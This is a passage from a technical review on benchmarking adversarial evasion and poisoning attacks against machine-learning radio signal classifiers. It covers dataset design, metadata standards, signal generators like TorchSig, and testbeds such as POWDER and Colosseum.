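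The attacks were also all digital. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes write that unconstrained attacks "substantially overestimate" the danger over the air, but nobody has checked the constrained figures against transmitted attacks. The constraints could understate the difficulty of attacking through altered packets, or they could exclude changes that a transmitter can make.

### When stored samples overstate the threat

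Each of these tests leaves out something that affects an attack over the air.

| Study | Task of the model | Real or recorded parts | Timing of the attack | Check on the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* | Modulation | None | Aligned | None |
| Flowers and colleagues | Modulation | None | Sent with the signal | Bit errors |
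| Zhang and colleagues | Protocol and modulation | None | Shifted by set amounts | None |
| Restuccia and colleagues, testbed | Device identification | Radios and channel | Attacker transmits alone | Movement of I/Q samples |
| Liu and colleagues, FIRE | Channel prediction | Radios and channel | Not aligned | None |
| Liu and colleagues, DLoc | Location | Recorded channels | Not aligned, simulated | None |
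| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Activities and people | Recorded CSI | Aligned | Not applicable |

Results on stored samples exaggerate the threat most when the attacker must use a separate radio to send a weak perturbation tailored to one block of samples. At a million samples a second, a block of 128 samples lasts 128 microseconds, so the signal has passed before an attacker using FGSM or PGD can compute the perturbation and transmit it, unless the attacker can predict the signal, as with a known preamble. White-box FGSM and PGD results on RadioML are therefore poor estimates of what a nearby hostile transmitter could do.

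Results on stored samples are much closer to reality if the attacker has already broken into the receiver, for example with malware. They fall in between if the sender adds the perturbation.

Software attacks also remain useful for testing defences. Whatever the channel does to a perturbation, the result is still a change to the classifier's input, so a model that withstands every change up to a given size also withstands every transmitted attack that arrives within that size. This reasoning requires a strong attack algorithm and a size limit high enough to cover a nearby attacker. But a model that fails in software may still be hard to attack by radio.

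A failed over-the-air attack is weak evidence that a system is safe, because a better-designed attack may succeed, as the trained filter did where replay mostly failed. Researchers who report such a failure should therefore show that the attack was designed to account for the channel and timing.

The size of the gap is still uncertain. Neither Restuccia and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how the same perturbation performed both in software and over the air at the same received power. That comparison would separate the effects of transmission from those of a weaker perturbation or a different model.

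## What would a usable dataset contain?

A usable dataset would contain clean and attacked recordings from the same sessions, recordings with ordinary noise in place of the attack, and a full description of the attacker. It would also specify which days, sites and receivers researchers may train on, because a model can fail on a new day even when nobody attacks it. Researchers have to recompute evasion attacks for each new model, so the dataset would need models and attack code as well as signals.

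The table lists the items for a dataset of evasion attacks sent from a separate radio. An item is essential if other researchers could not interpret the results without it.

| Item | Rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw I/Q samples at a stated scale | Essential | Other formats may lose the phase, and an amplitude limit means nothing without the scale |
| Clean recordings from the same sessions | Essential | They separate the attack's effect from that of the day or place |
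| Noise of equal power | Essential | It shows whether the perturbation's shape matters |
| Attacker's position, received power, timing and knowledge | Essential | They determine how hard the attack was to carry out |
| Measured channel from attacker to receiver | Essential | Others can use it to compute attacks on new models |
| Labels, sample rate and hardware settings | Essential | Nobody can reconstruct them later |
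| Several days and sites, with fixed splits | Essential | A random split can hide a model that has learned the room |
| Frozen models, attack code and threat model | Essential | They let others repeat the attack and adapt it |
| Several receivers recording together | Desirable | They show whether an attack on one receiver affects others |
| Receiver calibration | Desirable | It reveals distortion that could pass for an attack |
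| Transmitted bits | Desirable | They show whether the message survived |
| Hidden test set | Desirable | It stops people tuning to the test, but someone has to run it |
| Several attacker positions | Desirable | One position may be unusually good or bad |

For RF fingerprinting, several transmitters are essential too, since they are the classes.

### Signals and controls

Wong and colleagues give guidelines for building any RFML dataset. A dataset's creators first list every effect likely to degrade the signal in use, such as multipath or amplifier distortion, and decide whether each is fundamental to the task or a nuisance. They define the fundamental effects mathematically in a simulation, or document the hardware and surroundings in a recording. They vary the nuisance effects so that a model can't depend on particular values.

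These guidelines were written for ordinary signals. In an attack dataset, the clean and attacked recordings should differ only in the attack. The transmitter should therefore send the same bursts in every condition, and the researchers should switch between conditions every few seconds. If they recorded clean signals in the morning and attacked ones in the afternoon, a change in temperature could look like an effect of the attack. The attacker's radio should stay on during clean recordings, because a radio can leak a little energy even when it isn't transmitting.

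The noise control should come from the attacker's antenna, with the same average power and spectrum as the perturbation. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on clean signals, 80% with the noise and 50% with the perturbation. The attack lowers accuracy by 40 points, but noise produced without any knowledge of the model lowers it by 10. Without the control, researchers could mistake weak jamming for a successful evasion attack.

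An SNR or PNR label is also ambiguous without the sample rate and the signal's bandwidth. Wong and colleagues illustrate this for SNR with two signals that are both at 0 dB but have very different sample rates. If a signal fills half the recorded band, filtering out the rest removes half the noise and raises the SNR by 3 dB. If it fills a sixteenth, the gain is 12 dB.

### Measuring the attacker

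The power that matters is the power at the receiver, which researchers can work out from three short recordings made at the same receiver gain. One contains only background noise, with power $P_w$. Another contains the legitimate signal and noise, with power $P_c$, and the last contains the attacker's signal and noise, with power $P_a$. Then

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{P_a-P_w}{P_c-P_w}.$$

If the three powers are 1, 101 and 11 units, the PSR is 10/100, or -10 dB.

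To measure the channel, the attacker's radio sends a known sequence while the other transmitter is silent, and the receiver estimates how the channel changed it. The researchers should repeat this throughout a session, because the channel drifts. They should also log how many samples separate the start of the perturbation from the start of the burst, and whether the radios shared a clock.

A usable dataset should record separately whether the attacker knew the model, its training data, any defence, the transmitted signal and the channel. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" do not specify all of these.

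Including the transmitted bits would let researchers count bit errors, which Wong and colleagues treat as the radio counterpart of a visible change to an image.

### Where the fall from 85% to 9% comes from

The best evidence for splitting data carefully comes from fingerprinting without any attack. Papers often cite a fall in accuracy from 85% to 9%. *WiSig* attributes this fall to testing the same transmitter in a different channel, and *Tracking UWB Devices Through Radio Frequency Fingerprinting Is Possible* (Ardoin, Pauli and colleagues, 2025) also attributes it to a change of channel.

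The figures come from *Exposing the Fingerprint*, by Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues. They recorded 20 software-defined radios with the same type of radio circuitry, each repeatedly sending the same Wi-Fi frame. They trained a network on one day's recordings, then tested it on recordings from that day and from another. The rounded figures most closely match the test in which all 20 radios took turns using one antenna.

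| Connection to the receiver | Tested on the training day | Tested on another day |
|---|---|---|
| A separate antenna for each radio | Close to 100% | 5% |
| One shared antenna | 83.45% | 8.72% |
| One shared cable | 87.41% | 29.68% |

Random guessing would give 5%. The last two rows are for equalised samples, which the receiver has already corrected using its estimate of the channel.

The fall in accuracy from 85% to 9% therefore came from changing the day, since the devices shared the same antenna. Al-Shawabka and colleagues attribute the drop to the channel, which is plausible in a laboratory where people move around. But accuracy also fell by 58 points over a cable, where there are no passers-by or reflections from walls. Temperature, voltage or reconnecting the cable may also have changed the signal.

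Some of the fall may also come from how the group divided the data. They cut slices of 288 samples at random positions, so slices could overlap, and then used 70% of the slices for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. If slices from one transmission ended up in both the training and test data, the same-day results are too high.

The same paper reports a fall from 30% to 17% on Wi-Fi recordings supplied by DARPA. This comparison is weaker because the same-day test had 100 devices and the other-day test had 50. A simpler network did slightly better in the other-day test than in the same-day test, at 23% against 21%.

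Ardoin and colleagues changed the conditions more deliberately. They used a robot to turn 13 identical ultra-wideband transmitters, which send very short pulses for precise positioning, to 50 positions around a receiver. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error. Their better network scored 99.9% at positions it had trained on and 64.6% at three new ones. On another day, at twice the distance and elsewhere in the room, it scored 14.6%, compared with 7.7% for a random baseline. Because the day, distance and location all changed at once, the test can't show which mattered most.

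Madhow (2020) writes in *Learning RF signatures with complex CNNs* that deep networks "cheat whenever they can". They may learn the channel, the frequency offset or an identifier in the packet instead of the hardware's signature. To prevent this, all transmitters should send the same content and take turns in the same positions.

An attack study that ignored these effects could produce very misleading results. If clean accuracy had already fallen to 9% on the day of the attack, the attack could lower it by at most 9 percentage points.

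### Changing one thing at a time

The dataset should split training and test recordings by session, device and place, so that each test changes one of these factors and keeps the others the same. A final test can change all three. Every research group should use the same published lists of which recordings belong to each split.

Several receivers should record each burst at the same time. *MobRFFI* (Mazokha, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WiSig dataset did not do this and has no repeated recordings within a day. The paper introduces a new Wi-Fi dataset with up to four receivers, repeated recordings over many hours, and different devices for training and testing. When the receivers were combined, accuracy in telling known devices from unknown ones rose from 81% to 100% within a day and from 41% to 100% across days.

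Those results come from small groups of devices in one facility, and nobody attacked the system. Still, combining receivers may also help against attacks, and testing that would require recordings made by several receivers at the same time.

However, recording a transmission with several receivers at once creates a new way for data to leak between the training and test sets. With four receivers, all four copies of the transmission must go in the same set. The clean, noisy and attacked versions of a burst must also stay together.

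### Overlap with pretraining data

Fixed splits don't control what a model learned in earlier training. A wireless foundation model first trains on a large collection of signals, usually without labels, and then adapts to particular tasks. If that collection included the test recordings, or others from the same room, the model could already have learned the test conditions.

*Wireless Foundation Models* (Pacheco Huachaca, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) recommends that test data differ from pretraining data in at least one major factor, such as the signal source or protocol, the surroundings, the hardware or the interference. It calls a test in-distribution if its data come from the same source as the pretraining data, partial if the source is related but distinct, and out-of-distribution if the source is clearly different.

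In their table of 30 models for sensing and localisation, only seven had at least one out-of-distribution test, the hardest kind. Another 14 had partial tests, and nine had only in-distribution tests. These categories are broad, and an unfamiliar dataset may still resemble the old one in the way that matters for a particular attack.

The same precaution applies to attacks, which the survey does not cover. Anyone submitting a model should list its pretraining data, and the dataset's creators should keep the recordings from at least one site unpublished, because they can't stop others from pretraining on published recordings.

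### Recording the details with SigMF

SigMF, the Signal Metadata Format, stores a recording as two files. One contains only the samples, and the other describes them in JSON, a text format that people and software can both read. The description has three parts. The "global" part applies to the whole recording, "captures" give the receiver settings for each stretch of samples, and "annotations" label particular stretches, such as bursts.

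SigMF requires very little metadata. The global part must give the sample format and the SigMF version, but the sample rate and hardware description are optional, and the hardware description can be any text. A file can therefore comply with the standard and still be useless for an attack study.

SigMF has a deliberately small core, and users can add fields through extensions. NTIA's *Common Metadata* describes extensions for emitters, surroundings, sensors and waveforms. Oregon State University added its own fields for a LoRa fingerprinting dataset and required the transmitter's model to be recorded. An attack dataset could combine existing fields with a new extension.

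| Information | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Sample format, sample rate and a hash of the sample file | Core, global |
| Centre frequency, time and receiver location | Core, captures |
| Start, length and label of each burst | Core, annotations |
| Antenna model, gain and cable loss | Antenna extension |
| Modulation scheme | Signal extension |
| Transmitter, surroundings and receiver settings | NTIA extensions |
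| Target model, attack code, random seed, received power, timing and attacker's channel | New attack extension |

The attack's creators could mark the new extension as optional, so that software that doesn't support it could still open the recordings. A SigMF "collection" could link the four receivers' recordings of the same bursts. The collection stores a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each description file, and each description file can contain a hash of the samples. Users could then detect a change to either file.

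Calibration records show how the receiver changed the signal. NTIA's *Sensor Design Calibration and Integration* notes that software-defined radios often need calibration and describes automatic routines that measure, among other things, gain, noise figure (how much noise the receiver adds) and the 1 dB compression point (the level at which a strong signal comes out 1 dB weaker than it should). The compression point matters because a signal and a perturbation together may overload a receiver that can handle either one alone. NIST has published a comparable record for a collection of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, with tables of the hardware, software, measured gain and approximate noise floor.

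### Models, code and the hidden test

The dataset should include several frozen models and the code that produced the perturbations, with its settings and random seeds. Sagduyu and colleagues go further and propose a common library of wireless attacks and defences.

The threat model should define a successful attack and set the attacker's limits. For example, the attacker may know the model and the average channel but not the next burst, and may transmit at a PSR of up to -10 dB. Researchers could then design an adaptive attack without changing the threat model.

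For the hidden test, groups would submit models and the organisers would run them on unpublished recordings. The organisers could publish hashes of these recordings in advance, to prove later that they had not replaced the files. They would also need to compute new attacks on each submitted model.

### An illustrative design

Suppose a group wants to test attacks on RF fingerprinting with 20 transmitters and four receivers, over five days at three sites. It records six conditions with 1,000 bursts each, and keeps 1,024 complex samples from every burst. The number of recordings is

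$$20 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 6 \times 1{,}000 = 7.2\text{ million}.$$

At eight bytes per complex sample, they take up about 59 GB, less than the smaller edition of WiSig.

The six conditions could be:

| Condition | PSR at the target receiver |
|---|---|
| Clean | No attack |
| Noise | -20 dB |
| Noise | -10 dB |
| Universal perturbation computed without the channel | -10 dB |
| Universal perturbation computed with the channel | -20 dB |
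| Universal perturbation computed with the channel | -10 dB |

The perturbations are universal because the attacker can't know each burst in advance. The group computes them against one frozen model and one target receiver. The other three receivers show how the perturbations affect bystanders, which will usually have a different PSR.

Because the receivers record at the same time, the group needs to send 1.8 million bursts. At ten bursts a second, transmission takes 50 hours, compared with 200 hours if each receiver recorded separately. One session per site per day makes 15 sessions of three hours and 20 minutes each, plus time to set up and change devices.

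Almost all of those 50 hours are gaps between bursts. At 20 million samples a second, a burst of 1,024 samples lasts 51 microseconds, so all 1.8 million bursts take about 92 seconds. The group could send the bursts closer together, but longer sessions capture more of the channel's variation.

A model could train on the first 900 clean bursts of each run from days 1 to 3, at sites A and B, with receivers 1 to 3. That gives 324,000 training recordings. Day 4 at the same sites would be for tuning, and the remaining data would support these tests:

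| What is new | Days | Sites | Receivers | Recordings per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bursts | 1–3 | A, B | 1–3 | 36,000 |
| Receiver | 1–3 | A, B | 4 | 12,000 |
| Day | 5 | A, B | 1–3 | 120,000 |
| Site | 1–3 | C | 1–3 | 180,000 |
| Day, site and receiver | 5 | C | 4 | 20,000 |

The first two tests use only the last 100 bursts of each run, because receiver 4 also recorded the bursts the model trained on. The site test assumes the group visits all three sites every day. If each site needs its own days, that test changes the day as well as the site. The last test could serve as the hidden test.

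Millions of recordings don't make the results as precise as they might seem, because bursts from one session resemble each other. If the correlation between the model's results on any two of them is $\rho$, then $n$ bursts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration, 1,000 bursts are worth 9.9 and 100 bursts are worth 9.2. The group would therefore lose little by testing on 100 bursts per run and using the saved time to visit more sites. It might still want 1,000 for training.

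### What this design could not test

Twenty transmitters are too few to show how well a system would work with thousands. Al-Shawabka and colleagues tested two main networks on DARPA's Wi-Fi recordings. Without any attack, the larger network identified the sender of 63.1% of transmissions when there were 50 devices, but only 26.2% when there were 5,000.

Recording for five days can't show how hardware ages over months, and three sites are too few to represent homes, factories and streets. Because only one site is held back, the site test covers only one new place, however many bursts it contains.

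The attacker has one position per site and doesn't move. Testing three positions would mean recording each of the five noise and attack conditions three times and the clean condition once. The dataset would grow to 16 conditions, 157 GB and 133 hours of transmission.

Researchers could use the recordings to test a new defence against an adaptive attack simulated with the measured channel, but not against one transmitted over the air. The short bursts leave out most of a typical Wi-Fi packet, so the group would have to store complete packets to test whether the whole message survived.

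### Changes for poisoning attacks

In a dataset for evaluating poisoning attacks, the attacker's access to the training data matters more than the attacker's position. The dataset needs a clean training set, a poisoned copy and a record of every change to a signal or label. The threat model must state how much of the data the attacker can change and whether the attacker can change labels. Measured channels and attacker timing matter only if the attacker poisons the data by radio.

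The copy need not be large. Poisoning 5% of the 324,000 training recordings in the example would change 16,200 of them, which take up about 133 MB. The creators could publish only the changed recordings and a list of the originals they replace.

To test backdoor detection methods fairly, the organisers should withhold some triggers and the list of poisoned recordings. They should publish the training code and repeat the training with several random seeds, because a model may learn a trigger better in one run than in another. Frozen models with and without backdoors would help research on finding backdoors in finished models.

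### Changes for Wi-Fi sensing

A dataset for sensing should contain the received packets and the CSI that the receiver computed from them. Without the packets, researchers can't check whether a transmitted attack can produce a given change in the CSI. The records should also include the packet rate, antenna layout, subcarriers and channel estimation software.

People now matter more than transmitters, and they can't repeat a movement exactly. One solution would be to attack every second packet, which at 1,000 packets a second would give 500 clean and 500 attacked measurements of the same movement each second. The attacker would need precise timing, and the receiver must not average neighbouring packets.

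The test data should include rooms, device placements and, for activity recognition, people that don't appear in the training data. Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues argue that the most informative test puts a model in a new sensing situation, which a new dataset doesn't guarantee. They found that studies rarely isolate changes in room layout, device placement or users' behaviour. A model that identifies people has to be trained and tested on the same people, so its test data should come from a different day and room. The volunteers' consent would have to cover the packets as well as the CSI.

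## Can generators, testbeds or shared code replace a shared dataset?

Generators, testbeds and shared code could together largely replace a shared dataset for evasion attacks on modulation classifiers. Every group can produce the same clean signals with a signal generator and use shared code to compute new perturbations for each model. Researchers can then check whether an attack still works when a radio transmits it by using a testbed, a set of radios that outside groups can book. These substitutes are much weaker for RF fingerprinting and Wi-Fi sensing, which need data from real devices and real people.

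| Substitute | Can others repeat the experiment exactly? | Is the signal realistic? | Can it include an attacker? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal generator | Yes, with the same version, settings and seed | Only where someone has modelled the effects well | Yes, in software | Computing time |
| Channel emulator | Nearly: the channel repeats, but the radios vary slightly | Real radios, simplified channel | Yes, as another radio | Booking and training |
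| Over-the-air testbed | No | Yes, for that site | Yes, with permission to transmit | Booking, training and spectrum |
| Shared attack code | Yes, if the data and models are fixed too | Depends on the data | Yes | Maintenance |

### How TorchSig builds a signal

TorchSig is a free toolkit that generates labelled radio signals and trains models on them. Boegner and colleagues released it in 2022 with Sig53, a dataset they proposed as a successor to RadioML.

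*TorchSig 2.0* (Oh, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) describes software that starts with signals free of hardware imperfections. It applies a series of simulated transmitter faults to each signal, adds the signals together with noise, and applies a series of simulated receiver faults to the sum. Nearly every fault has a set probability of occurring. In the transmitter, for example, the amplifier distorts the signal 75% of the time, and the I and Q channels are mismatched 25% of the time.

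This design would suit attack research because a researcher could add an attacker's signal just before the receiver stage, so that it went through the same simulated receiver as the legitimate signal. RadioML's finished files don't allow this. TorchSig can already control how often signals overlap, but the effects that Oh and colleagues list include no adversarial perturbations, so the attack has to come from other code.

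TorchSig imitates the effects of hardware without simulating the hardware itself. When a real receiver changes its gain, the signal level changes while the noise stays mostly the same, but TorchSig scales both. It therefore can't fully reproduce an attack in which an attacker's strong signal makes the receiver lower its gain and a weak signal is lost in the receiver's own noise.

### What Sig53 contains

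Sig53 has 53 classes from six modulation families, in blocks of 4,096 samples. It has fixed training sets of a million clean signals and 5.3 million impaired ones, and a fixed validation set of 106,000 signals for each kind. Researchers can apply their own channels to the clean signals, including an attacker's channel.

All the impaired signals have noise and, except for the OFDM classes, a randomly varied pulse shape. Six other effects each apply to only some of the signals. Half of the signals go through a random fading channel with 2 to 20 taps (delayed copies), and 70% have a frequency error of up to 16% of the sampling rate. The other four effects are phase shifts, time shifts, resampling and mismatches between I and Q.

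Sig53, like the 2018 RadioML set, defines SNR by energy per symbol. Most of its signals have about two samples per symbol, so converting their PSR to a PNR requires a correction of about 3 dB.

Larger networks are more accurate than smaller ones on Sig53, which was not the case on the 2018 RadioML set. Accuracy rose from 62.75% for the smallest EfficientNet tested to 67.46% for the largest, and a transformer reached 70.22%. Boegner and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, so it is unknown whether Sig53 also separates robust models from fragile ones.

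### Fixing a dataset with a version and a seed

Software produces "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed sets where the formula starts. According to TorchSig's documentation, the same seed always gives the same random values in the same order. A group could therefore publish a few lines of settings that others could use to generate the same signals.

Sharing a generator instead of a dataset would save a lot of storage. At eight bytes per complex sample, all of Sig53 takes up about 213 GB. Boegner and colleagues also trained networks on 32 million signals generated during training, which would have filled about a terabyte if stored. Training on these signals raised the largest EfficientNet's accuracy from 67.46% to 69.73%.

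Reproducing a TorchSig dataset requires the seed and other settings, including the dataset's length, its level of impairment and metadata such as the range of SNRs. The number of parallel processes may also matter, because one of TorchSig's data loaders gives each process a different seed. If the user sets no seed, that loader picks one at random.

The software's version matters most, so a paper that reports only "TorchSig data" has not identified its dataset. By 2025 TorchSig had had 18 releases, including a complete rewrite that March, and its documentation has since reached version 2.1.1. The number of signal types has grown from 53 to 57 and then to more than 70, according to TorchDSP's *torchsig* page. Oh and colleagues write that users can easily recreate the older kinds of dataset in version 2.0, but a recreated set may contain different signals even if it follows the same design.

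It is safer to generate the training signals and distribute the test signals. Sig53's impaired validation set takes up only about 3.5 GB, and a hash would let users check that they have the right file. Distributing the test signals also keeps small rounding differences between computers from changing the test.

Open code also lets others check how a dataset was made, which a finished file alone does not. Peraton Labs (2022), where several of Sig53's creators worked, promotes the dataset as "reviewable" as well as reproducible. Sathyanarayanan found the errors in RML2016.10a through its open code.

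### How far simulated signals are from recorded ones

Clark and colleagues trained one type of network many times, on either recorded signals or signals from a simple simulation. They tested every copy on recordings from the Virginia Tech farm, in tasks with three, five or ten classes. Networks trained on simulated signals classified simulated test signals well, but on the recordings they generally scored no more than twice the level of random guessing, or about 20% with ten classes.

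The simulation varied the noise, frequency error and sampling rate but left out the channel and the radios' faults, so this gap applies to a crude generator. O'Shea and colleagues lost only 7 points with a better-matched simulation and much cleaner recordings.

Clark and colleagues also drew the simulated noise and errors from the range they had measured in the recordings. Average accuracy on the recordings rose by a relative 5% with three classes and 8% with five, but fell by 5% with ten. They concluded that the missing channel and hardware effects mattered more.

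Clark and colleagues estimate that reaching 95% accuracy without simulated data would take 1,093 days of continuous recording for the ten-class task and 1,661 days for the five-class task. The five-class estimate may be higher because two of the classes, 16-QAM and 64-QAM, are hard to tell apart. Both estimates are extrapolations far beyond the data, based on the assumption that accuracy could eventually reach 100%.

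These tests involved no attacks. As with RadioML, a generator too crude to train a working classifier could still be good enough to compare two attack algorithms.

### Ray-traced channels and learned generators

A ray tracer calculates the paths that radio waves take through a 3D model of a place. The resulting channels are therefore specific to a particular street or room, unlike Sig53's random fading. *Colosseum* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2024) describes public tools for generating such channels. Users load a map or building model, place the radios, set their routes, and compute the channel between every pair of radios for each millisecond.

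Simulation results are repeatable if researchers control the random numbers. Sionna's *Random number generation* guide explains that a single seed makes results repeatable in this open simulator, as long as the user's code draws random numbers only from Sionna's own generators. If an attack picks its random starting points some other way, that seed alone will not make the results repeatable.

Learned generators imitate recordings. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces signals while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Sagduyu and colleagues cite GANs that imitated LTE and FM broadcasts, but in 2020 they found little work on using GANs to produce training data for wireless models. A GAN needs recordings to learn from, so it can add to a small collection but can't replace it. It may also miss rare conditions, and others can reproduce its output only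 if they have the trained generator.

### Real channels on POWDER and ORBIT

POWDER, run by the University of Utah, has programmable outdoor radios. Researchers from universities, government and companies can use it remotely, according to US Ignite, a non-profit that supports wireless testbeds. According to the grant summary on HigherGov, users can be anywhere in the world and the platform also includes mobile radios.

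POWDER also helps with access to spectrum, which independent researchers often lack. US Ignite reports that it is one of several sites the Federal Communications Commission has designated as Innovation Zones for wireless research. An attacker would be another radio controlled by the researchers, who would still have to avoid interfering with other people's signals.

ORBIT, a shared testbed at Rutgers University, is an indoor grid of radios that outside researchers can use remotely. WiSig, one of the best public fingerprinting datasets, was recorded there.

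Neither testbed can repeat an over-the-air experiment exactly, because cars and people move and other transmitters come and go. A second group can use the same radios and software, but the channel will be different, so both groups need enough runs to show how much their results vary.

Eide (2025), in *CyberPowder Fellows Program (2026)*, an announcement to POWDER's users, writes that today's testbeds also "require significant training to use". The fellows programme offers this training, but only to graduate students based in the United States. Much of the money is public. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the programme behind POWDER an extra $7 million to test one kind of cellular network.

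### Emulated channels on Colosseum

Colosseum, at Northeastern University, combines real radios with emulated channels. It has 128 radios, each with its own server, and *Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies* (2024) describes it as publicly accessible. Users book radios and load their own software. The emulator receives what each radio transmits, applies a stored channel and passes the result to the other radios. Each pair of radios has its own channel, so an attacker's signal and the legitimate signal reach the receiver through different channels, as they would over the air.

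The stored channel is the same in every run, and *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) calls the environment "controlled and repeatable". The I/Q samples will still differ, because the radios add new noise each time and may not start at exactly the same moment. A rerun years later may also use different equipment, as Polese and colleagues were already replacing Colosseum's servers in 2024.

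The channels are simplified too. The emulator keeps at most four paths between two radios, with delays of up to 5.12 microseconds. Polese and colleagues report that their measuring tool is accurate to 0.5 dB for a path's strength and 20 nanoseconds for its delay, which is less than half a sample at 20 million samples a second. They give no figure for phase, which matters more to an evasion attack.

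A stored channel also complicates the threat model, because anyone who can read the scenario file knows the attacker's channel perfectly, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate it. A benchmark on Colosseum would need a rule about whether attackers may use the file.

### A jamming experiment in two places

In at least one security experiment, researchers jammed a Wi-Fi-like signal on Arena, a real indoor testbed at Northeastern, and then repeated the test in an emulated copy of Arena on Colosseum. On Arena, a narrow jamming signal reduced the data rate by 37–43%, and one covering half the band reduced it by 94–96%. Polese and colleagues report similar trends in the emulator. In another study, which used a commercial jammer, the emulator matched real measurements of data rate, signal quality and connection status with an accuracy of up to 98%.

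This is encouraging, but both comparisons come from the laboratory that runs Colosseum, and 98% is the best case. Jamming is also easier to emulate than an evasion attack because its exact phase and timing matter much less.

Polese and colleagues mention no released attack recordings in their account of these experiments. Colosseum has produced other data, including a collection of Wi-Fi and cellular signals sharing a band. Its great advantage for attack research is legal, because the signals stay inside the emulator and researchers can jam or deceive a receiver without disturbing anyone.

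### The rfml library

*rfml* (Flowers and Headley, 2019), which began as material for a conference tutorial, is the closest thing to a shared toolkit for attacks on modulation classifiers. It downloads RML2016.10a, splits it evenly by class and SNR, trains a network and attacks it with FGSM or PGD. It also includes adversarial training.

Users set an attack's strength as a ratio of signal power to perturbation power, so they don't have to work out what an amplitude limit means for a particular dataset. In the library's example script, FGSM at a PSR of -10 dB cuts accuracy on signals at 18 dB from 83.1% to 9.2%, about the level of random guessing. Flowers and Headley warn against using the script for evaluation because it probably tests the network on some of its training data.

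The library also contains a simulated transmitter, channel and receiver, so researchers can count bit errors, which they can't do with RadioML's files. In another example, the receiver got 7.8% of bits wrong at an SNR of 0 dB, where theory predicts 7.9%. Because the transmitter and receiver are written in PyTorch, an attacker can compute gradients through them as well as through the classifier.

The original repository is still online but no longer very active. Ecosyste.ms' tracking page, *Radio Frequency Machine Learning with PyTorch*, dates the last change to September 2024 and counts 56 copies made by other users. FGSM and PGD are also too few attacks for a thorough test. The project's page points to general libraries with more attacks, such as Foolbox, but these were not designed around radio power budgets.

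Newer tools cover other parts of the problem. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes' software attacks Wi-Fi sensing models. *RFML Tutorial*, a set of teaching materials, includes a prototype program that loads trained models and scores them on test sets. Adding attacks to such a program would bring it close to what RobustBench does for images.

### Common data or local data?

Researchers disagree about whether everyone should use the same data. Boegner and colleagues argue that comparing models requires a fixed set of examples, and Adesina and colleagues want public datasets that include attacks for the same reason. Clark and colleagues conclude that recordings relevant to the intended use will always be the most informative. DeepSig, too, now advises researchers to build their own datasets.

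A common dataset can show which of two defences works better under the same conditions, but not how well either would work in a particular factory. Recordings from that factory can show this, but if every group uses its own recordings, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the defence or the site.

Groups that test on their own local data can make their results partly comparable by also testing a shared reference model. In a hypothetical example, attacks lower the accuracy of an undefended reference model by 30 points at one site and 60 at another. A defended model that loses only 10 points at the first site has avoided 67% of the accuracy loss, while one that loses 15 at the second has avoided 75%, so the second defence did better relative to the reference despite losing more points. The attacks must follow the same rules at both sites, and even then different defences may work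 better at different sites.

### The closest thing to a benchmark

For evasion attacks on modulation classifiers, the best combination would be a fixed version of TorchSig to generate training signals, a downloadable test set, and shared code to compute new attacks on every model at the same measured PSRs. Unusual defences would need extra attacks. None of this requires radios, and any group could repeat it. TorchSig and rfml both use PyTorch, so joining them should be fairly easy, although somebody would have to maintain the combined code.

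Models that did well could move on to Colosseum, where one radio would act as the attacker and everyone would use the same stored channels. Polese and colleagues suggest such reference scenarios for certifying AI in cellular networks, and compare them to the standard datasets of computer vision. A smaller number of over-the-air tests would come last, on POWDER or at the site where the model will work. Sagduyu and colleagues recommended the same order in 2020, from simulation to emulation to real channels.

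Poisoning attacks would need only the first stage. A group could publish a script that alters certain signals and labels in a generated training set, and other groups could run it to get the same poisoned data.

RF fingerprinting still needs recordings. A generator can give simulated devices random hardware imperfections, but a model trained to tell them apart learns only how the generator represents those imperfections. Colosseum uses real radios, but every signal passes through an emulator with another 128 radios, which probably add their own imperfections to the fingerprint. Wi-Fi sensing has a similar problem, because someone would have to model people's movements before an emulator could reproduce their effect on the channel. In both fields, testbeds are more useful for making a shared dataset than for replacing one.
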